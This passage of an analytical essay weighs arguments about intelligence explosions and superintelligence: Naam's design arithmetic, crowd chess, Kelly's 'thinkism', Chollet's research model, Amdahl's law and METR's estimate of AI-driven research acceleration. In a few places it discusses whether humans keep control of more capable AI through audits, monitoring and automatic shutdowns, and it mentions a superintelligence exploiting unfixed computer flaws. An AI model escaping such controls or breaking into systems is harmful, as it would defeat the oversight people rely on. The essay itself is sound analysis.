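Intel's computers have become vastly faster, but its engineers think at the same speed as those of 1970, and every new chip has to wait for them. This weakens the example, because Intel's whole loop could speed up if machines did the engineers' work as well. Vinding replies that even with a million times as many agents writing software, hardware production and energy would soon become the bottleneck, and the question would become whether the entire economy can grow explosively. This argument is stronger than the one about Intel, but it concerns only the speed of progress. That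 many agents could still be far more capable than any company, even if they had to wait for electricity.

Naam also does some arithmetic. Suppose that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and that an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. It could then design a successor about 41 percent more intelligent than itself. The successor could manage a gain of only 19 percent, and the gains would keep shrinking. Multiplied together, they come to

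2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2

so intelligence would never more than double, which Naam says is "Not a takeoff." He is right that this is no explosion. But the first AI was already twice as intelligent as its makers, so the last would be four times as intelligent as the whole team. If the team were large, that would be close to what Genewein and colleagues mean by superintelligence. The square is also only an analogy, which Naam takes from the simulation of molecules, and nobody knows how the difficulty of designing minds really grows.

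He is more convincing when he says that the first smarter-than-human AI would not come close to equalling the tens or hundreds of thousands of people whose work made it possible. That seems right for a single copy of that AI.

### Kasparov against the World

Adding more people does not always make a group better than one exceptional person. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team that anyone could join, and tens of thousands of people did. They had a day to choose each move. They discussed it on a forum, read advice from four strong young players, and voted. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky concludes that people often combine their abilities very inefficiently, presumably because speech carries so little information between brains.

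Voting may have been part of the problem too. Suppose that 101 people choose between two moves, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of picking the better one. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if the better move looks wrong to most players, so that each has only a 40 percent chance of picking it, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. Moves that look wrong to most players often decide chess games between experts. Good advice can help a crowd find such moves, but only if enough voters follow it.

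The World still played far better than most of its members could have alone. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Discussion and advice had evidently turned a crowd of mostly ordinary players into a dangerous opponent, though Kasparov had the advantage of being able to read its plans on its public forum.

Kasparov's win over the crowd was only one game, and chess suits a single mind unusually well because one person can see the whole problem on the board and a move can't be divided among several people. He could not have beaten the same crowd at building an airliner, where the work can be divided. He had also learned from trainers, books and other masters, so his skill came partly from other people. His win shows that a large group does not always outthink an individual, but it is little evidence about groups that divide up their work and no evidence about how well machines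 could combine.

### Speed, communication and the best idea

Companies divide up their work, so they are a better test than a crowd of voters. But hiring more people cannot speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. If a project takes 1,000 hours of thought, and 200 of those hours form such a chain, no number of employees can finish it in less than 200 hours. A mind that thought a hundred times as fast could do the whole project alone in 10 hours, though it would still have to wait for any experiments, as the company would.

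Communication gets harder as a company grows, much as wiring gets harder as a brain grows. Most employees of a large company never speak to each other. They rely on managers and documents, which convey only a small part of what each person knows, and when an engineer leaves, the company loses much of what that engineer knew. Copies of an AI could exchange complete records of their work, though each copy would still need to find the relevant parts.

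A company's best idea also improves slowly as the company hires more people. Suppose the quality of people's ideas about a problem follows a normal distribution. On average, the best idea among 1,000 people will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best among a million about 4.9. A thousand times as many people therefore adds less than two standard deviations, and somebody still has to recognise the best idea. If a machine's *typical* idea were six standard deviations above the human mean, it would usually beat the best of the million.

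Nobody knows whether a machine could do that, and the calculation assumes that one person's idea is enough. An airliner needs thousands of good ideas from people who understand engines, software, metal fatigue and safety law. Companies are very good at combining such specialists. To outperform a company, a machine would need a quick mind, the specialists' breadth of knowledge, and the contracts, staff and equipment to act on its ideas.

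### People who use AI as a tool

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that comparing people with machines is misleading, because people will have the machines to use. They argue that power is what matters, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and technology have enabled them to change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as one more technology of this kind, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

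The claim is interesting only if people contribute something of their own, because anyone can match an AI by doing whatever it recommends. A child can beat the world chess champion by copying a program's moves, without being a good player. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They attribute this to how slowly people think, and say that speed is irrelevant in most areas. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and keep overall control. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

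Human help once made chess programs play better. In 2005 two American amateurs won an online tournament by using ordinary computers skilfully, against opponents who included grandmasters with their own computers. The amateurs' skill lay in making up for the programs' weaknesses. As the programs grew stronger, those weaknesses disappeared, and human help came to add almost nothing.

Most jobs are less self-contained than a game of chess. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that studies of professionals using AI in realistic conditions generally find a modest benefit, and that AI assists people more than it replaces them. The few exceptions include copywriters and translators, many of whom have lost work. These findings fit the tools argument but don't establish it. A professional who does better with an AI than without one may still do worse than the AI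 alone, as grandmasters usually do when they overrule a chess program.

A job can also include many tasks besides the one a machine does well. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy's description of truck drivers, who also inspect and repair their trucks, keep food at the right temperature, talk to customers and do paperwork. Levy expects machines to take over these tasks much later than motorway driving.

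Narayanan and Kapoor were writing in 2025, about systems much weaker than today's. As AI improves, more tasks will probably become like chess, where AI does better alone. But people also decide what is worth doing and whether the result is good. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of such specification and oversight.

Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the jobs, but whether people stay in charge of an AI is a separate question from whether they are as capable as it is. Shareholders can keep or lose control of a company whose engineering they don't understand. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if a person has to approve every action an AI takes, the person usually ends up approving them without real scrutiny, or the business loses to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns. If these work, people will keep their power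 because they designed good controls, and the AI could still be far more intelligent than its owners.

### Arguments inside a single model

The most recent version of the social argument is *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, by three Google researchers (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). They say the idea of one titanic machine mind is "almost certainly wrong" because intelligence has always grown by becoming more social. They give primate groups, language, writing and bureaucracy as earlier "intelligence explosions". They write that a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the accounting system was in effect more intelligent than he was.

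They say that none of these explosions was an upgrade to individual brains, but their first example, the growth of primate intelligence with group size, suggests otherwise. The usual evidence for it is that primate species living in larger groups tend to have larger brains for their size, particularly in the cortex. Group life may have caused this upgrade, but the brains of individual animals still improved. Their other examples all come from one species, humans, who have to cooperate through slow speech and writing.

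They also have evidence from machines. Reasoning models are language models that learn to write out long chains of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects, along with conventional models built from the same starting points. Another AI then searched the written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as asking and answering questions, changing perspective, or reconciling opposing views. Its ratings agreed fairly well with a human's.

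Kim and colleagues compared the models problem by problem and controlled for the length of the reasoning. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each reasoning model displayed these signs than its conventional counterpart.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering questions | 35 | 46 |
| Changing perspective | 21 | 38 |
| Reconciling opposing views | 19 | 34 |

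The signs were also more common on harder problems. On a chemistry question, for example, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included objections to its own earlier ideas, while the conventional model reached a wrong answer without any.

A comparison like this cannot show that the conversation causes better answers, so Kim and colleagues also intervened directly. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in conversation, and accuracy rose. When they trained small models on an arithmetic puzzle and rewarded only correct answers in the right format, the models still began to question themselves and change perspective. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster on the puzzle than those first trained on monologues, especially early on.

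This is good evidence that a habit of arguing back and forth helps language models reason. But the word "society" overstates it, because a single network produces all the voices. When it writes "wait, that's not a word", we could equally well describe it as one careful thinker checking its work. The models trained on dialogue took an early lead, which suggests that conversation is a quick way to learn to reason, but not that it is the only way.

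This result is a problem for critics like Cegłowski. If good reasoning needs disagreement, and one model can supply that disagreement itself, then a machine can get at least some of the benefits of a group on its own. It would still lack whatever a real group learns from having members in different places, because disagreement within one model can't add facts the model has never encountered.

Evans and colleagues reject the picture of a single mind that leaves everyone else behind, but they don't predict modest progress. They write that the question "is not whether intelligence will become radically more powerful", but whether people will build the social institutions it needs. They expect eight billion people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions.

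### A society of copies

Defenders of superintelligence can accept nearly all of this and reply that the society could consist of machines. In *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines people needing angels to keep assigning them tasks and putting their projects back on track. Groups of people have founded businesses and gone to the Moon without such help. Byrnes concludes that groups of future AIs with the general abilities people have wouldn't need help from people either.

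A society of AIs could be very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI, which takes better algorithms into account, has been growing about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, people could run ten billion copies of an AI for every copy they can run today, which is more than the number of human beings. The trend may well not last, and more advanced systems may need much more computing power per copy. But a society of AIs would not need ten billion members, and about 10,000 agents were enough for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

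A more serious objection is that copies tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the estimates of a million copies is no better than averaging those of two equally accurate independent thinkers. Human groups also share errors, but their members have different upbringings and experiences. Engineers could reduce the correlation by training the copies on different material, giving them different jobs, or mixing models from several companies. Evans and colleagues describe agents that already split into copies, give each a separate part of a task, and combine the results. It is still unclear how much real diversity this produces.

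A society also needs ways to settle disputes, divide up work and catch errors. Evans and colleagues point out that social scientists have studied these problems for a century, and that AI researchers have hardly used the results. Human institutions took thousands of years to develop. A society of AIs could start from what people have written about them and try new arrangements much faster, but a million copies would not necessarily organise themselves well just because each one is clever.

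The argument that intelligence depends on society gives no reason to think that the society must consist of people. A critic who says intelligence needs human institutions in particular would have to explain what humans provide that machines could not. Today humans provide a great deal, including electricity, chips, laboratories and most decisions about what to work on. If machines took over more of that work, the argument would give no reason to expect their society to stop at the human level.

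It matters whether there is one mind or many, because many agents might not act coherently. Yudkowsky says it makes little practical difference whether a system has a hundred agents or one, provided that it pursues its goals coherently. Agents that work for rival companies or governments could expose each other's mistakes and limit each other's power. Evans and colleagues want institutions that encourage this, such as a labour department's AI that audits companies' hiring systems. On their figures, a trillion agents would mean 125 for every person. Even if no agent dominated the rest, people could find it very hard to keep up with a society in which they made up less than 1 percent of members.

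## Whether more thinking makes discovery faster

The enormous amount of thinking that a trillion AI agents could do might not lead to an enormous number of discoveries, because researchers also have to run experiments and wait for the results.

### Kelly on thinkism

Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay in The Technium. He thought that not much would happen on the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He was replying to a story about what such an AI would do in its first week. In the story, the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, works out how to design proteins, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later a package arrives, and its contents assemble themselves into advanced nanotechnology.

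His main example is ageing. He says nobody could discover how cells age just by reading everything biologists have published and thinking hard about it, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet and has to come from experiments. In his later essay on The Technium, he adds that experimental results often contradict each other, so researchers need more experiments to resolve the contradictions. The speed of an experiment also depends on the organism being studied. A laboratory mouse lives two or three years, so a full test of whether a drug makes mice live longer takes about that long, whoever designs it.

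Kelly also says that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would know nothing new without a particle collider. This is an overstatement, because physicists can also learn by reasoning about data they already have. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1915 Einstein explained the difference with general relativity, without any new measurement. The Higgs boson supports Kelly's claim better. Theorists predicted the particle in 1964, but physicists did not detect it until 2012, after building a large enough collider.

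Biology has a similar mixed case. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months or years. But it had to be trained on about 170,000 shapes that biologists had worked out over several decades, just as Kepler needed Brahe's measurements.

Better thinking can also shorten the wait by improving the experiments. In the earlier problem of finding the one infected sample among 1,000, suppose each test takes a day. Repeatedly halving the group takes ten tests in a row, or ten days. A cleverer researcher could give each sample a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures at once, one for each digit, putting a sample into a mixture if it has a 1 in that position. The ten results would give the infected sample's number after one day. Nobody could find it sooner, because the test takes that long. Kelly is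 right that most experimental questions have a minimum time like this, but human scientists may still be far from it.

He also doubts that simulations avoid the problem. A simulation is faster than the real process only if it leaves something out, and researchers have to check it against the real process, which runs at its usual speed. That is true, but engineers learn a great deal about aircraft wings without simulating every molecule of air. Cells are harder to simulate because nobody yet knows which details matter.

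### Does science advance in a straight line?

In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) argues that science advances at a roughly constant pace even though its resources grow exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years during the twentieth century. Yet he says physics made no more progress from 1940 to 1990 than from 1890 to 1940. If discoveries get harder as fast as resources grow, a self-improving AI would slow down unless somebody kept giving it exponentially more computing power.

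Chollet later added a note recommending a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades. Physicists tended to prefer work from the 1910s to the 1930s, while ratings in chemistry and medicine rose only slightly over the century. These judgments are opinions, and it can take decades to see how important a discovery is, but they fit Chollet's claim quite well. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, but he blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to slow down a single machine.

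Chollet also built a small model of a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random difficulty between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and chose the discoveries that would give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310, and the third 246. Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially.

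His numbers don't fit that conclusion. If impact fell by the same factor each time, the third researcher would have achieved only about 120, not 246. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, close to the 801, 1,133 and 1,387 we would see if total impact grew with the square root of the number of researchers. To see why, suppose researchers take every discovery whose impact is at least k times its difficulty. If k doubles, half as many discoveries qualify, and they are half as difficult on average, but their average impact stays the same. Total effort therefore falls to a quarter while total impact falls to a half, so four times the effort achieves twice the impact.

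Under this rule, when effort grows exponentially, impact also grows exponentially, at half the rate, until researchers have achieved about two-thirds of the field's total possible impact. After that, the field does run out of discoveries. So Chollet's own assumptions imply rapid progress in a young field and stagnation in an exhausted one. He accepts that a self-improving AI could advance exponentially at first if enough big discoveries were available, but nobody knows how many remain to be made about intelligence.

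### Why research gets harder

In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it takes to sustain Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Genewein and colleagues cite the economists' estimate that keeping up this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number needed rose about 7 percent a year for some forty years, so each researcher's contribution halved roughly once a decade. Bloom and his colleagues also found that research productivity declined in farming and medicine.

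One likely reason is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Another is what the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. The more people have already discovered, the longer a newcomer has to study before adding anything. In American patent records, Jones found that inventors were becoming older at their first invention, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams. He also found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their most famous work rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

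The burden of knowledge, meaning the growing amount researchers must learn before they can discover something new, should matter much less to AI systems, because engineers can copy an AI that has already learned. But if the easy discoveries have already been made, the remaining ones will be harder for AI systems too.

Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours or weeks by moving computers from other work or installing new ones. If the effective computing power for AI kept growing about tenfold a year, the number of AI researchers could grow far faster than the 7 percent a year that Moore's law required. This is a strong answer to the worry about a shortage of researchers, but Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers still have to wait for experiments.

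### A straight line on one scale and a curve on another

The dispute over linear progress depends partly on units. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess ratings. A 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If programs gained 50 points a year, a graph of their ratings would be a straight line, but their odds against a fixed opponent would grow exponentially, improving tenfold every eight years. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better.

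Sceptics often overlook that the gains in chess from better hardware look linear partly because the rating scale is logarithmic. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper against the singularity cites a finding that exponential improvements in hardware bring only linear gains in performance. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy makes the same point about chess and asks whether designing machines is similar.

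The figures for chips have the same problem. Bloom and his colleagues treat equal *percentage* increases in transistors as equal progress. But if the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows about three-million-fold in 43 years. If we counted transistors added instead, output per researcher would have risen more than 100,000-fold over the same period.

It helps to judge progress by a measure that people care about for its own sake, such as life expectancy, which has risen in nearly a straight line in the healthiest countries for most of the past two centuries. But the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 some twenty years later, so Chollet was wrong to say, in a passage that MIRI reproduces, that medicine has made linear progress on essentially all its measures. Still, health improved much more slowly than gene sequencing,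 which is a point in his favour.

### What world GDP shows

In the essay that Yudkowsky answers, Chollet also claims that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky replies that a graph of world GDP on almost any timescale refutes this. Adjusted for inflation, world GDP has grown about 3 percent a year in recent decades, doubling about every 23 years. Growth was far slower before 1800. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the very long run, growth rates have risen roughly in proportion to population.

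This does refute Chollet's general claim, but it tells us less about self-improving AI. GDP grows partly because there are more people, and it measures output, not knowledge. Growth has also been slower since the 1970s than in the 25 years before. An influential model by Charles Jones, which Ord discusses, shows how growth can be exponential even as discoveries get harder:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays constant, technology grows more slowly than exponentially, and when β is 1 it grows linearly. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, so does technology. World GDP could therefore have grown as it has even if a fixed number of researchers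 would have made slower and slower relative progress.

With AI, the researchers can be a product of the research. If C is the available computing power and A is now the efficiency of AI software, the number of AI researchers is proportional to CA. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of computers, growth now speeds up whenever λ is greater than β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But the equation leaves out the time each experiment takes.

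### Researchers who think 1,000 times faster

Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky guessed that AI progress would be about 50 times as fast if researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster but their computers stayed the same. He guessed that making the computers 1,000 times faster instead would speed up progress by at most a factor of 5.

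A simple formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, gives a way to check these guesses. Suppose that a share s of a project's time goes on things that nobody can speed up, and that everything else becomes k times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

| Share that cannot speed up | Gain if the rest is 10 times faster | Gain if the rest is 1,000 times faster |
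|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 48 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 |

If half of a project's time is spent waiting, even researchers who think infinitely fast can only double the pace. Yudkowsky's 50-fold gain requires waiting to take up only about 2 percent of the time, in which case faster computers would hardly help. For faster computers to bring a fivefold gain, computing would have to take up about 80 percent of the time, and faster researchers would then speed up the project by at most about 25 percent.

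Both guesses can be right only if the shares are not fixed. Yudkowsky expects the sped-up researchers to change how they work, by running smaller experiments that finish sooner. Economists often describe this kind of substitution by multiplying powers of the inputs, a formula with no fixed ceiling. If progress is proportional to (thinking speed)^0.57 × (computing speed)^0.23, a 1,000-fold increase in thinking speed multiplies progress by about 51, and a 1,000-fold increase in computing speed multiplies it by about 5.

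Kelly and Yudkowsky disagree largely about how far clever planning can replace experiments. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this with data from four AI companies. They found that researchers and computing power could easily replace each other under one set of assumptions, but hardly at all under another.

### AI research at Anthropic

The best evidence from practice is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, measured on an index that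 combines many tests (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The estimate is uncertain, since other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that disclosure could help other developers.

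The tests mostly have clear answers, which may make AI look more useful for research than it is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that for AI progress to have doubled in speed, researchers' work must have sped up much more. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as from better methods, so doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so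 labour has to speed up by a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at a factor of about twelve.

Cotra's calculation is good evidence for part of Kelly's view, since most of a tenfold gain in labour doesn't reach the final result. It doesn't show that further gains are impossible. If Amdahl's law applied and a tenfold speed-up in labour had doubled progress, AI would have been unable to speed up about 44 percent of the work, and progress could never exceed 2.25 times its old pace. Progress could go much faster than that if planning can partly replace experiments. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If labour at Anthropic became 100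 times as productive and progress stayed near double its old rate, Kelly would look right about AI research as well as biology.

Progress might be very rapid even if each generation of AI takes some minimum time. Ord argues that a self-improving AI cannot reach infinite ability in a finite time unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero, which he thinks highly unlikely. But if each generation doubled computing speed and took a minimum of one month, twelve generations in a year would multiply speed by 4,096. Real minimums may be much longer, especially for hardware. Ord says that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, while improving how companies train a model takes months.

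### A drug trial and the pace of organisations

Medicine has some of the longest waits. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In September 2026, the company announced that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

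The company took less than two and a half years to go from choosing a biological target to testing the drug in people, which began in early 2022. If approval comes on schedule, the whole process will have taken ten or eleven years. Even if the work before human trials had taken no time, that would have saved less than a quarter of the total.

AI could bring patients many more new drugs without making any single trial faster. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from 10 to 30 percent, the same number of trials would produce three times as many approved drugs. Some drugs would still fail because patients differ in ways that nobody can fully predict.

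Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI itself. They agree that clinical trials are a bottleneck, but object to ending the discussion there. For example, regulators could change their procedures, and computer simulations might replace some tests.

The development of the COVID-19 vaccines supports the view that thinking is not the only limit on the speed of discovery. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Vaccines usually take many years to develop. Governments and companies saved most of that time by paying for factories in advance, overlapping the stages of testing, and reviewing results quickly. They still had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus to show that the vaccine worked.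 A more intelligent planner might have found other ways to save time, but people would have had to agree to them.

### Slow effects and superintelligence

None of these delays shows that superintelligence is impossible. Kelly wrote in 2008 that nothing seemed to prevent people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and probably a smarter one, perhaps well before 2045. But he argued that such a machine would not immediately cure ageing.

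Other claims concern how soon superintelligence could arrive. Kelly later argued that thinkism fails for intelligence too, because inventing new kinds of minds takes experiments and trial and error. This is probably right, but experiments on AI run on computers and often take hours or weeks rather than the lifetime of a mouse. Chollet's picture of a field running out of discoveries comes closest to ruling out superintelligence. It would do so only if the discoveries ran out before AI got far beyond human ability, and his model doesn't indicate how capable AI would be by then.

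Kelly's argument also applies mainly to new knowledge of the physical world. A machine could prove theorems without a laboratory, as AI systems already do, or write software that millions of people install the same day. It could also break into computers through flaws that nobody has fixed. A superintelligence might therefore change some parts of life very quickly, before its first drug trial had finished.

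## Whether any mind is general and whether minds can be ranked

Arguments about what a superintelligence could discover depend on the assumption that one mind can be more intelligent than another. Ordinary experience gives some reason to doubt this, because everyone is good at some things and bad at others. A brilliant surgeon may get lost in her own city, and a man who can't add up a restaurant bill may be good at settling his family's quarrels. If nobody can say which of them is more intelligent, it may make no sense to call a machine more intelligent than everybody.

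### Squirrels and the ladder

Kevin Kelly extends the observation to animals. He writes on The Technium that a squirrel can remember for years exactly where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. This probably overstates squirrels' memory, since they also find nuts by smell, but Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, does find thousands of its own seed stores months after hiding them. Kelly also doubts that anyone could rank animals as different as an octopus, a horse, a parrot and a blue whale by intelligence. He concludes that intelligence is a bundle of many separate abilities, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He expects AIs to think differently from people, as calculators and search engines already do, without ranking above them.

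He is attacking a picture he finds in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which intelligence is a line with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other. Enthusiasts often describe it as a ladder that runs from an ant up to Einstein, with many more rungs above him. The ladder relies on everyday intuition as much as the critics' arguments do. People often call one classmate cleverer than another, or dogs cleverer than hens, and the ladder turns these comparisons into a scale. Adding rungs above Einstein is not evidence that anything could be that intelligent. Mental abilities do tend to go together in humans, but a pattern in one species doesn't show whether a machine that is good at logic will be good at calming a baby.

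Kelly is right about the ladder, but his conclusion doesn't follow. In the same essay he predicts that no single AI will do everything better than people do. If that prediction is meaningful, so is the opposite prediction that a single AI will do everything better, even if that one turns out to be false.

### The centre fielder

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used baseball to answer Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing centre field takes several different skills, such as running, throwing, and hitting both accurately and hard. Every major league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, and is therefore a far better centre fielder, so nobody has to decide how many good throws are worth one home run. In the same way, one mind could be more intelligent than another by being better in every respect.

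A reader objected in the comments on the post that we know what skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them, but can't do the same for intelligence. That is true, but we can often compare two minds without a theory of their parts, by checking whether their diagnoses were correct or their bridges stayed up.

A more serious difficulty is that being better in *every* respect is a very demanding standard. If a machine has an independent 99 percent chance of beating people at each of 100 skills, it has only a 37 percent chance of beating them at all 100, but a better than 99.9 percent chance of beating them at 95 or more. Superintelligence requires superiority at *nearly* all cognitive tasks, so a few weaknesses would not disqualify a machine.

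When one mind does better than another on most tasks but not all, ranking them requires deciding how much the exceptions matter. Suppose people score 60 on each of 100 tasks, while a machine scores 90 on 95 of them and 20 on the other five. The machine's weighted average falls below the human one only if those five tasks get more than about 43 percent of the total weight. Someone could choose such weights, but would have to defend them. A ranking can therefore stay the same even when people disagree a lot about which tasks matter. This is probably why most people are comfortable saying that humans are more intelligent than hens, but hesitate over dolphins and gorillas.

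If Felten is right that intelligence consists of many abilities, we should expect machines to keep overtaking people in one after another, as they have for decades, and there may be no particular day when AI reaches the human level.

### A proof with three boxes

Chollet thinks general intelligence does not exist. In a passage that MIRI reproduces, he writes that "we know this for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that no learning or search method beats any other on average across all possible problems. The theorem is true, and a small example can show why.

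Suppose each of three boxes, A, B and C, may or may not contain a prize. A learner opens A and B, then has to predict whether C contains one. There are eight possible arrangements. The table compares a copycat, who guesses that C will be the same as B, with a contrarian, who guesses that it will be different.

| A | B | C | Copycat | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
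| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong |

Each is right four times out of eight. No other learner could do better, because the arrangements come in pairs that are identical in A and B and differ in C. A learner who has seen only A and B must make the same guess for both members of a pair, so the guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The same proof works for any number of boxes. The order in which people search the boxes also makes no difference to how often they succeed. They find a prize at the first attempt in four arrangements, at the second in two, at the third in one, and not at all in the remaining one.

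The proof depends on giving all eight arrangements equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the past is no guide to the future. Under that assumption, someone who had seen a coin land heads a thousand times in a row should still think tails is as likely as heads on the next flip.

A little regularity breaks the tie. Suppose all the boxes contain prizes 30 percent of the time, none do 30 percent of the time, and the other six arrangements share the remaining 40 percent equally. The copycat is now right 73 percent of the time and the contrarian only 27 percent. Our world has far more regularity than this. As Yudkowsky says in the MIRI reply, people could walk on the Moon because electrons have the same charge there as on Earth, and what they had learned about physics still applied.

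The theorem covers every learner, so if it showed that no machine could be much more generally capable than a person, it would also show that no person could be more generally capable than a chimpanzee, or than somebody who guesses by tossing a coin. MIRI quotes Scott Aaronson's comment that citing this theorem to say anything useful about the limits of AI is "not a promising sign."

### Four ways to predict a coin

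Yudkowsky also uses coin flips to show that one learner can be more general than another. The least general learner in his example always assigns heads a 73 percent chance. That estimate is perfect if the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, and terrible if it lands heads 7 percent of the time.

Laplace's rule of succession can adapt to either coin. After M heads and N tails, it gives the probability that the next flip will be heads as

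(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it is 151/227, or about 0.67. The rule assumes that every possible bias is equally likely at the start. The formula can be derived by picturing a ball thrown at random onto a line, where the coin's chance of heads is the share of the line to the left of that ball. Each flip is another random throw, which counts as heads if it lands to the left of the first ball. After M heads and N tails, there are M + N + 1 balls on the line, with M + N + 2 gaps between and around them. The next ball is equally likely to land in any of these gaps, and M + 1 of them are to the left of the first ball.

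Laplace's rule uses only how often heads has come up to predict the next flip. If the flips repeat heads, tails, tails forever, the rule's estimate of the chance of heads approaches one third for each flip. A person soon sees the pattern and predicts every flip after that correctly.

The most general learner in Yudkowsky's example is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that predicts using every computer program that could have produced the flips so far. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose a program 100 bits long is producing the flips. That program starts with a weight of at least 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Each time Solomonoff induction gives the actual result a probability of one half or less, that result rules out programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. This can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence continues.

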